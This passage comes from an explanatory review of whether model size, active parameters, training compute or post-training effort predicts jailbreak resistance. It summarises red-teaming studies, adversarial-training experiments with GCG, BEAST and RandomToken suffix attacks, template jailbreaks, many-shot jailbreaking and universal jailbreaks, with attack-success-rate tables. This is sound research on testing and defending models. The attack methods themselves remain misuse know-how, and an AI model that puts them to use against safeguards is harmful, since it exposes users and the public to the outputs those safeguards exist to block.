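# Which measure of model scale, if any, predicts jailbreak resistance

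## What counts as scale, and what counts as jailbreak resistance

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token using billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts during training. Developers also train most public models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training or its developer's policy forbids.

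Models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. Measuring a model's resistance takes a lot of testing, and the result becomes outdated as people invent new attacks. But size is a single number that many developers publish on the day of release. If it predicted resistance, buyers and regulators could estimate resistance with much less testing, and developers could expect the problem to ease as models grew.

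Published results conflict on whether larger models are more resistant to jailbreaks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) tested one developer's models at three sizes and found that, with one kind of safety training, the larger ones were harder to attack. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested attacks on ten models from eight developers and found no relation between size and resistance. The results conflict partly because the studies were designed differently, and partly because "scale" can mean at least four things and researchers measure "resistance" in several ways.

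### Why size might help or hurt

Three sources describe an expectation that larger or more capable models resist jailbreaks better, but none found much support for it in its own tests. Many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, for instance as a scene in a story, and larger models should be better at spotting the intent behind the disguise because they generally have a better grasp of language. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which presents a jailbreak method, describes this view as intuitive, and *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) treats it as conventional. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies the expectation to capability in general, saying that one might have expected more capable systems to resist attacks better even without extra protection.

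In an early study, Ganguli and colleagues compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters in four versions: a plain model, a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, a model that generated several answers and kept the least harmful, and a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the trend for the other versions was flat.

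The opposite expectation starts from the fact that a jailbreak puts a model's own abilities to work. *Jailbroken* (2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training:

- Competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak sets these aims against each other. Extra parameters do not remove the conflict, which lies in what the training rewards.
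- Mismatched generalization. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. A larger model picks up more in pretraining, such as the ability to read an unusual text encoding, so the uncovered territory may grow unless the developer widens the safety training to match.

A small model that cannot decode an encoded request cannot comply with it, so it will look resistant in a test for reasons unrelated to safety.

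Both expectations can hold, but for different attacks. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted simple jailbreak prompts much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but describes it as likely to be more vulnerable to attacks that exploit its greater abilities. GPT-4 was also newer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

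### Four candidate predictors

Total parameters are all the learned numbers in a model. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a single token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the two counts are equal.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides much of each layer into sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model in which each MoE layer has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which the router picks eight. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion (about 5.5%) are active for each token. It is not obvious which count should matter for jailbreaks, because total parameters limit how much a model can store, while active parameters limit how much computation it can do on each token.

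Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much, or four more operations. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use nearly the same accounting to price attacks on models.

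The number of training tokens can affect training compute as much as the number of parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the formula to a range of open models. Trinity Large, an MoE model with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The dense Qwen3-8B has a fiftieth of the total parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives a higher figure of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

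Post-training effort, the remaining candidate, has no unit. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses "post-training" for all training outside pretraining. For Llama 3, this meant several rounds of fine-tuning on example answers and on preferences between answers, with safety measures added at the same stage. Computing time would be a poor measure of this effort. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 of 2,788,000 GPU hours, under 0.2%, and GPU hours leave out the work of people who write training examples or hunt for jailbreaks. Much post-training also aims at coding or reasoning and has little to do with refusal.

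Researchers can measure one part of this effort when they do the training themselves. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) trained models on successful attacks against them, which is called adversarial training, and reported the compute this used as a fraction of pretraining compute. Such figures are rarely public for commercial models, so researchers use rough proxies, such as whether a model had a given stage of training or which company made it.

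Total parameters, active parameters and training compute can rank the same two models differently. They do so for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, based on the figures in each model's report.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | DeepSeek-V3, by 1.7 times |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | Llama, by 10.9 times |
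| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | Llama, by 1.05 times |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama, by 11.5 times |

Meta's published compute figure matches the formula's result (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵), while DeepSeek's figure comes from the formula alone. If DeepSeek-V3 were the easier of the two to jailbreak, ranking the models by total parameters would give evidence that size reduces resistance, while ranking them by active parameters or compute would give evidence that size increases it. All these measures also depend on what developers disclose. For example, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) leaves Google's Gemini models out of its chart of size against resistance because Google does not publish their parameter counts.

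### Measuring resistance

A jailbreak test combines a harmful request with an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hazard, which is the kind of harm at stake, such as violent crime, from the attack, which is the technique that repackages the request. A judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether the reply counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge as a function J(R; P), which is 1 if the reply R to the harmful prompt P meets the criteria for success and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of J, or the share of harmful requests (in some cases, of attack attempts) that end in compliance.

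An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. An attack that works one time in 20 will work at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the same model can have an ASR of 5% or 40% depending on the number of tries. The ASR also depends on the judge, the choice of requests and the model's settings, so ASRs from different studies are hard to compare.

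Researchers also have to decide how to treat requests that a model answers without an attack. Howe and colleagues count only requests that the model refused before the attack. Maple and colleagues report a Resilience Gap, the rate of safe replies to plain requests minus the rate under attack. Across their eight systems, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A small gap can also mean that a system was already unsafe without an attack, or that it failed to understand the reworded request. A system that refuses everything has a gap of zero but is useless.

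How such a gap is measured can decide whether model size appears to matter. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, wrapping harmful requests in a jailbreak raised the ASR of the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) by 59.0 percentage points and that of the 72-billion-parameter model by only 10.8. The contrast mostly disappears when the change is measured in odds (successes divided by failures). The jailbreak multiplied the odds of success by between about 6 and 18 for all twelve models in the study. The large models started from a much lower ASR, so a similar multiplication of the odds raised it by fewer percentage points.

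Other measures track how much work an attacker has to do. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two models, one jailbroken on the first try and the other on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten tries, both have an ASR of 100%. They instead add up the computation the attack uses and report the average amount at which half of the attacks have succeeded. But this measure depends on model size. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so ten tries against a dense 70-billion-parameter model use about ten times the target-side compute of ten equally long tries against a 7-billion one. The larger model therefore looks harder to break even if it is jailbroken after the same number of tries. Counting tries avoids this problem, and Young reports the average number of conversation turns before a jailbreak alongside the ASR.

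For the best-defended systems, testers often measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that works on a given system across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so the time needed to find one, rather than whether one exists, now separates good defences from bad. Its experts tested two systems released six months apart on requests about biological misuse, and needed 10 minutes for one and over 7 hours for the other. The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one. The estimates for four leading models ranged from $58 to more than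 $14,000. The upper figure is a lower bound, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the two most resistant models.

### Models, deployed systems and agents

Parameters and training compute are properties of a model, but many tests attack a deployed system, which may contain more than one model. Its safeguards can include trained refusal, input and output filters, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers. Meta released a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to screen the inputs and outputs of Llama 3. Llama 3.1 405B has the same parameter count with or without Llama Guard 3, but testing the two together can give a different result from testing the model alone. Maple and colleagues expect systems with such guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than models without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can switch off the filters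 and monitors.

Jailbreaks also differ from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually a victim in an indirect injection, and an injected model may do something harmful without producing forbidden content. Model size could affect the two differently. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on notices to pilots and found success rates between 52.9% and 63.9%, with no trend by size, but this result concerns injection and should not be counted as evidence on jailbreaks.

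### Correlation, R² and confounding

Studies often summarise the relation between size and ASR as a correlation, a number from −1 to +1. Negative values mean that larger models tend to have lower ASRs, positive values mean the opposite, and values near 0 mean that there is no steady trend. Spearman's correlation, written ρ, uses only the rank order of the models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), ρ between parameter count and ASR was −0.64 across seven models. This is a fairly strong correlation, but with so few models, one at least that strong would turn up about 12% of the time if size had no bearing on ASR. There were also exceptions to the trend, such as a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters that had an ASR of 62.0%, compared with 30.8% for a Llama model with 3 billion.

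When a straight line is fitted to predict one quantity from another, R² is the share of the variation in the first that the line accounts for. It equals the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The UK AI Security Institute reports an R² of 0.097 between models' scores on a science benchmark and their resistance in an AI agent security competition, so capability, as measured by that benchmark, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance.

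Even a high R² does not show that size causes resistance. A confounder is a factor that varies together with size and also affects resistance, and the most obvious one is the developer's safety training. Take an invented case with two developers and six models:

| Developer | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training | ASR of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 20 | Light | 60% |
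| B | 50, 100, 200 | Thorough | 20% |

Quadrupling model size makes no difference at either developer, and the whole gap between the developers comes from safety training. But plotting all six models together, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a correlation of −0.90 and an R² of 0.81, so size seems to account for most of the variation. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the developer of the small models had given them more thorough safety training, a benefit of size could have disappeared from the combined figures.

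Looking at each developer separately solves the problem here, but only because each has several models. If each had released just one, no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of size from that of safety training, and Young's ten models from eight developers come close to that situation. Comparing sizes within one developer's family is better but can still mislead. *Dialogue Injection Attack* points out that models of different sizes may have had different alignment training, and suggests that Llama 3 70B may have had more up-to-date alignment data, which would make it look as though size had helped. Researchers can rule this out by training the models themselves and changing only the size.

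## Experiments that train the same model at many sizes

Experiments that change only a model's size are expensive because every size needs its own training run, so most use models far smaller than commercial ones. The results suggest that without safety training, greater size protects a model only on some tasks, and that larger models learn more from each example during safety training.

### An early test with human attackers

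Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chat assistant to say something harmful. The workers did not know which model they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores each reply for harmlessness, and recorded the lowest score in each conversation.

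The RLHF models improved with size only when judged by the preference model's scores. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds of model.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the scores. RLHF trains a model to score well with a preference model, so the researchers were measuring something close to what they had trained for, and the larger models may simply have been better at achieving it. The larger assistants may also have received better feedback during training, because the preference model grew with the assistant. The 52-billion-parameter assistant was trained with a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and the 2.7-billion-parameter assistant with a 2.7-billion-parameter one.

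The ratings were also inconsistent. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. With that much disagreement and only three model sizes, a modest benefit of size could easily go unnoticed.

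The choice of safety method mattered at least as much as size. The models that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful ones were the hardest to attack at every size, though often by being evasive. The RLHF models matched them on the preference model's scores only at 52 billion parameters.

### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues tested more sizes and used automated attacks. They mainly tested Pythia, a family of ten open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, which makes the family unusually good for isolating the effect of size. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a stronger and more recent family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

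For most of the tests, they turned the models into classifiers. They replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, and then trained each model on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. An attack succeeds if it makes a model mislabel an example it had labelled correctly.

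Making a classifier mislabel a film review is very different from getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, but classifiers are easier to test because the right label is known and no judge is needed. Even tiny models can also do the task, so researchers can compare sizes over three orders of magnitude. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia classifier got at least 98% of emails right on a spam task, while the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refused only about 56% of plain harmful requests.

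All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) improves a string step by step, using the model's internal calculations as a guide. BEAST builds a string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. Under GCG, the effect of size on Pythia depended on the task:

- On IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, the ASR fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest.
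- On Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters had a higher ASR than one with 124 million, which is over 50 times smaller.
- On WordLength, where the model decides which of two words is longer, size made no apparent difference.

Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, with size seeming to help on IMDB and on a task of picking the more harmless of two conversations, but not on Spam. Robustness also varied less between sizes than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes, and suspect that Qwen2.5's very large pretraining dataset, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

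Some of the unevenness is probably chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the Pythia experiments, describes classifiers made from several checkpoints in the last 3% of each model's pretraining. The checkpoints were almost identical, but attack success rates against the classifiers varied widely. Such random variation could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase.

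The attacker's budget had a much more regular effect than model size. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack, roughly as

log(odds) = a × log(attack compute) + b

where a measures how much the attacker gains from spending more. If a is 0.5, for example, four times the compute doubles the odds. The researchers measured attack compute as a fraction of the target's pretraining compute, so that larger models would not look stronger just because they cost more to run. On most tasks a was somewhat lower for larger models, so extra spending bought the attacker less. There were exceptions. Under GCG, size made little difference to a on WordLength and on a password-matching task, and when BEAST attacked the Pythia spam classifiers, the larger models had the worse trend.

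### Size with safety training

Size helped most clearly in models that had already been through safety training. Howe and colleagues ran GCG on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and GPT-4o as the judge. The attack success rate fell at every step up in size, even though the test excluded requests that a model answered without an attack, which should have made the smallest model look better, if anything.

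They attribute the trend to larger models learning more from the same safety training. But Qwen2.5's developers, who did that training, published little about it and may have treated the sizes differently. The trend may also depend on the test. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a different set of harmful requests to attack three of the same chat models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found similar ASRs for all three.

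Howe and colleagues therefore did some safety training themselves, using their classifiers. They chose adversarial training, and each round had four steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, and add the results to a pool of attacked examples.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, with up to 80% from the pool and the rest unattacked. The draw favours recent attacks and ones that fooled the model badly.
3. Train the model to give the correct label for all 1,000.
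4. Save a copy of the model for testing, then start again with a slightly stronger attack.

This worked quickly at every size. On several tasks the ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Accuracy on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given attack success rate (ASR), but they needed more compute. A model with ten times the parameters uses about ten times the compute on each example, so it would have to learn from a tenth of the examples to match the smaller model's total compute, and the larger models did not reduce the number of examples by that much.

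Larger models have the advantage when attack examples are scarce, as when people have to find them by hand. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes this advantage as profound. When software can generate attacks easily, compute matters more, and small models take less of it to protect. Either way, adversarial training improved all sizes at similar rates, so large models that started with a lower ASR kept their lead but did not widen it.

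### Attacks that were not in the training

Real attackers can use methods that the developer did not train against, so Howe and colleagues also tested whether the protection carried over to other attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and model size made no difference to how well the protection carried over.

Model size mattered when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text, where it always appeared in training. When the attacker put it 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their resistance on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put it at the beginning, models of any size were not reliably protected.

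The group's results on training models against a weak attack and testing them with a strong one changed over time. In 2024 they trained models against RandomToken, tested them with GCG, and reported that only the larger models benefited. In the later paper the smaller models benefited more, and their attack success rates fell from above 95% to below 75%. The later test used a much stronger version of GCG (128 search steps, up from 10), which may explain the difference. It is hard to draw any conclusion about size from these two results.

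### Attackers against defenders

Adversarial training makes attacks more expensive, but attackers can also spend more. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs to reach an ASR of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A straight line on such a plot means that

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

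where s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the attacker's costs, so the two sides stay level if both double their spending. With a slope below 1, the attacker gains ground. If the slope were 0.5, doubling the defence compute would raise the attacker's costs by only about 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), and the defender would have to quadruple spending to offset a doubling by the attacker.

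The slope was below 1 for every size tested on Spam, so the attacker had the advantage against any given model. That advantage was larger when the attacker used a method or a position that the training had not covered.

However, the lines for larger models sat further up and to the left, so for the same amount of defence compute, a larger model took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, sufficiently large models would take more compute to attack than to defend, even though each line still had a slope below 1. A defender could then stay ahead of attackers by moving to a larger model as well as by doing more adversarial training.

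This is an extrapolation from small classifiers, and it depends on how one counts compute. The plot shows the attacker's compute for a single input, whereas the defender trains the model once and the protection applies to every input, so the defender's position is better than the plot suggests. On the other hand, Howe and colleagues worked out a new string for each example. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can spread the compute over many requests, which makes the defender's position worse. Attacks on larger models also take more compute partly because the models take more compute to run, and this matters less to an attacker who only needs a few tries.

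### How fast the cost of defence grows

Howe and colleagues showed that larger models need more compute for adversarial training, but did not fit a formula for how much more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) fits one to their published Pythia data. Canale registered the method and decision rules in advance, which leaves less room to choose an analysis for its result.

The analysis covered eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each training run on Spam, Canale measured the total defence compute, including the cost of generating the attacks, needed to bring the ASR under GCG down to 10%. The ASR also had to stay there at the next test, and accuracy on unattacked emails had to remain within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 runs (two per size) reached the target. Canale then fitted

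B = a × N^α

where B is the defence compute needed, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. The estimate of α was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the defence compute (10^0.60 ≈ 4.0), or between 2.6 and 6.0 times using the ends of the interval.

The number of training examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42. A model ten times the size needs about 38% as many examples (10^−0.42 ≈ 0.38), but each takes about ten times as much compute to process. Total compute therefore rises by a factor of about 3.8, close to the direct estimate of four.

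All four classification tasks in the data gave exponents below 1:

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Defence compute for ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

An exponent below 1 favours developers of large models. Every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size, while the compute needed for defence grows more slowly. On Spam, the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

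The true exponent could well be higher. To use similar amounts of compute at each size, Howe and colleagues had trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and they strengthened the attacks used in training more slowly for the small models. This probably made the small models seem to need more compute to protect than they did, which would lower the estimated exponent. Canale repeated the analysis on the four smallest sizes, which had the same number of rounds, and got 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the compute needed rises faster among the larger models, in which case the formula would underestimate it for models beyond the range tested.

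The exponent also applies to only one training method. With RandomToken training, no model of any size reached a 10% ASR against GCG. The lowest ASRs were between 15% and 35%, so increasing model size did not compensate for the less effective training.

### Models that differ only by chance

Pythia has only one pretraining run for each size used in these experiments, so some of the apparent effects of size on attack success rate could be due to random variation between runs on the same data.

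*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chance in training affects a model's jailbreak resistance. The researchers started with 75 published models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset (a seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the data). They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

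This gives the rate at which each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 prompts. Correlating two models' rates shows whether the same jailbreaks work on both. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt. The last column shows how often two jailbreak templates whose rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model ranked in the opposite order on the other.

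| What the two models share | Correlation | Template order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 2.2% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 25.3% |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 26.6% |

Pretraining a model again on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked on it almost as much as switching to different data did. The most effective of 91 templates was the same for both pretraining runs in only 27% of pairs. Reusing the seed did not make the results much more consistent. When Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice from its original seed, tiny differences in how the hardware did the calculations were enough to lower the average correlation to 0.844.

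Another experiment tested whether the pattern depended on the safety training. For three of the pretrained models, the safety examples were replaced with the same number from other public datasets. The new examples made the models much more resistant, with the average rate of non-refusal falling from 0.49 to 0.25. But the pretraining run still had a large effect on which jailbreaks worked. The difference in correlation between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that didn't barely changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175.

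### What chance means for comparisons of size

Most studies of size test one model at each size. Chang and colleagues estimate that when one model's average non-refusal rate is used to estimate the rate its training data usually produces, the standard error is 3.44 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 4.9 points (3.44 × √2). If other sizes are equally noisy, two models would have to differ by nearly 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Training three models at each size reduces the standard error for each size to 1.99 points and the required difference to about 5.5 points.

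These figures are averages over thousands of prompts covering many kinds of jailbreak. A study that uses one attack on one model per size is probably noisier, because the success of individual templates varies so much between pretraining runs. Small differences between neighbouring sizes are therefore weak evidence that size matters. A steady trend over many sizes is stronger evidence, and so is a very large gap, such as the 80 points between the smallest and largest Pythia models on IMDB.

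To account for chance, Chang and colleagues also compared models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, using three pretraining runs and four rounds of safety training at each size. All the models received the same safety training, using one of the 25 datasets. The average non-refusal rate was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. The twelve 1-billion-parameter models all fell between 0.463 and 0.512, so the drop from 300 million is far too large to be an accident of one training run.

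This is some of the best evidence that size helps when safety training stays the same, though the measure is crude. Any coherent reply that the judge does not label a refusal counts as a non-refusal, even if it contains nothing harmful. The judge also missed many refusals. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers lowered the average for the 150 models from 0.528 to 0.278. They do not give corrected figures for the smaller sizes, so some of the trend could come from the judge making more mistakes on small models.

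Increasing the model's size from 300 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the non-refusal rate by 21 points, slightly less than the 24-point drop from changing the safety examples at a fixed size of 1 billion.

### How far the results apply to larger chat models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B is about 35 times the size of the largest Pythia model and 400 times the size of the largest models that Chang and colleagues trained. Ganguli and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, but at only three sizes and with the safety training of 2022. None of these experiments can show whether a trend that holds from 10 million to 10 billion parameters would continue, level off or reverse at 400 billion.

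These experiments also cannot show which measure of scale matters. All the models are dense, so total and active parameters are the same number. Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute rises in proportion to parameters, and the results cannot separate the effects of the two.

The detailed results on adversarial training come entirely from classifiers. These results are useful because many companies use classifiers to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. But a chatbot has to refuse a wide range of harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar, which is much harder than learning to ignore a string of odd tokens at the end of an email. Developers also combine several kinds of safety training and add separate safeguards, whereas Howe and colleagues tested only adversarial training.

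These experiments also cover a narrow range of attacks. Howe and colleagues and Canale studied short strings of tokens, and Chang and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts that did not adapt to the model. None of them tested an attacker who holds a conversation and changes tactics after a refusal. Ganguli and colleagues used human attackers, but mostly untrained ones. The researchers themselves found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked, but the data they released contains no such attacks. For some attacks, size may be a disadvantage. Canale cites earlier research on many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In that research, larger models needed fewer examples before they complied.

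## Tests of released model families at several sizes

Most evidence about models that people use comes from families that a developer releases at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Comparing sizes within a family controls for the developer but not for differences in training. A developer may train a small model partly on the outputs of a large one, release the sizes months apart, or give them different amounts of safety training, and outsiders can rarely check. Studies disagree about whether larger models resist jailbreaks better, and some found that they were easier to jailbreak.

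### An early finding of no effect

*HarmBench* (2024) is a standard set of harmful requests and attacks that many later studies have reused. The paper tested four attack methods on six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness within families. Robustness differed substantially between families, so the paper concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

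For most requests, an attack counted as successful if the model attempted the harmful task, however badly, so the score didn't depend on the model's competence. The exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Attacks of this kind succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because a model can only reproduce text it has memorised, and larger models memorise more.

### A steep fall with size

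*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Anidipta Pal, reports that larger models resist jailbreaks much better. Pal tested twelve models in two phases. In the first, each model received 400 plain harmful requests, 80 in each of five categories such as fraud and cybercrime. In the second, it received the same requests inside published jailbreak templates, ready-made texts that can wrap around any request. An automated judge counted a reply as a success only if the model actually fulfilled the request, and one person rechecked a tenth of the replies.

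The table shows the two families with three sizes each, and two models that did not follow the trend. The last column subtracts the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, many of which were incoherent.

| Model | Parameters | ASR, plain requests | ASR with jailbreak | Log-odds shift | ASR with jailbreak, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 39.7% |
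| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 | 16.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion (MoE) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 | 35.2% |

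With 400 requests, sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points, so the drops within each family are far too large to come from the choice of requests. They also exceed the roughly 10-point gap that chance in training could produce between two models, based on Chang and colleagues' estimate for much smaller models.

The log-odds shift measures how much the jailbreak templates helped the attacker. If p₁ is the ASR with plain requests and p₂ the ASR with templates, then

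shift = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

For the smallest Qwen model, the odds of success rose 18-fold, from 0.134 (11.8 successes for every 88.2 failures) to 2.42, a log-odds shift of ln(18) ≈ 2.9. For the largest, they rose about eightfold, from 0.018 to 0.144, a shift of ln(8) ≈ 2.1. Across all twelve models, the odds rose roughly 6- to 18-fold, which corresponds to shifts of 1.7 to 2.9. The shift averaged 2.33 for the smaller models and 2.00 for the larger ones, but Pal considers this weak evidence of a difference because a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies could account for nearly all of the gap.

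The roughly constant shift suggests that the larger models were mainly better at refusing harmful requests in any form, rather than at resisting the templates in particular. The odds of success against the smallest Qwen model were 7.3 times the odds against the largest with plain requests, and 16.8 times with templates. On the log scale, about 70% of the gap with templates was therefore already present without them. The same calculation gives 77% for Llama. These shares are rough, since the largest Qwen model complied with only about seven of the 400 plain requests.

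#### The models that broke the trend

Phi-3.5-mini, from Microsoft, had less than half the ASR of Llama 3.2 3B, which is nearly the same size, and half that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To look for a reason, Pal recorded the internal activations of Phi-3.5-mini and the smallest Qwen model on 120 pairs of refusals and compliant replies. Pal then measured how far apart the two kinds of reply were using Cohen's d, the distance between two groups' averages in units of the groups' spread. In Phi-3.5-mini, d fell from 6.78 with plain requests to 3.97 with templates, so refusal and compliance stayed clearly distinct. In the Qwen model, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, which left the two almost completely mixed. This is only weak evidence about the cause, because the comparison covers just two models and one is more than seven times the size of the other.

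Mixtral 8x7B had a far higher attack success rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion parameters per token, so its result fits the trend for active parameters but not the one for total parameters. It is also the oldest model in the study, and weaker safety training would explain its result just as well.

#### What else changed with size

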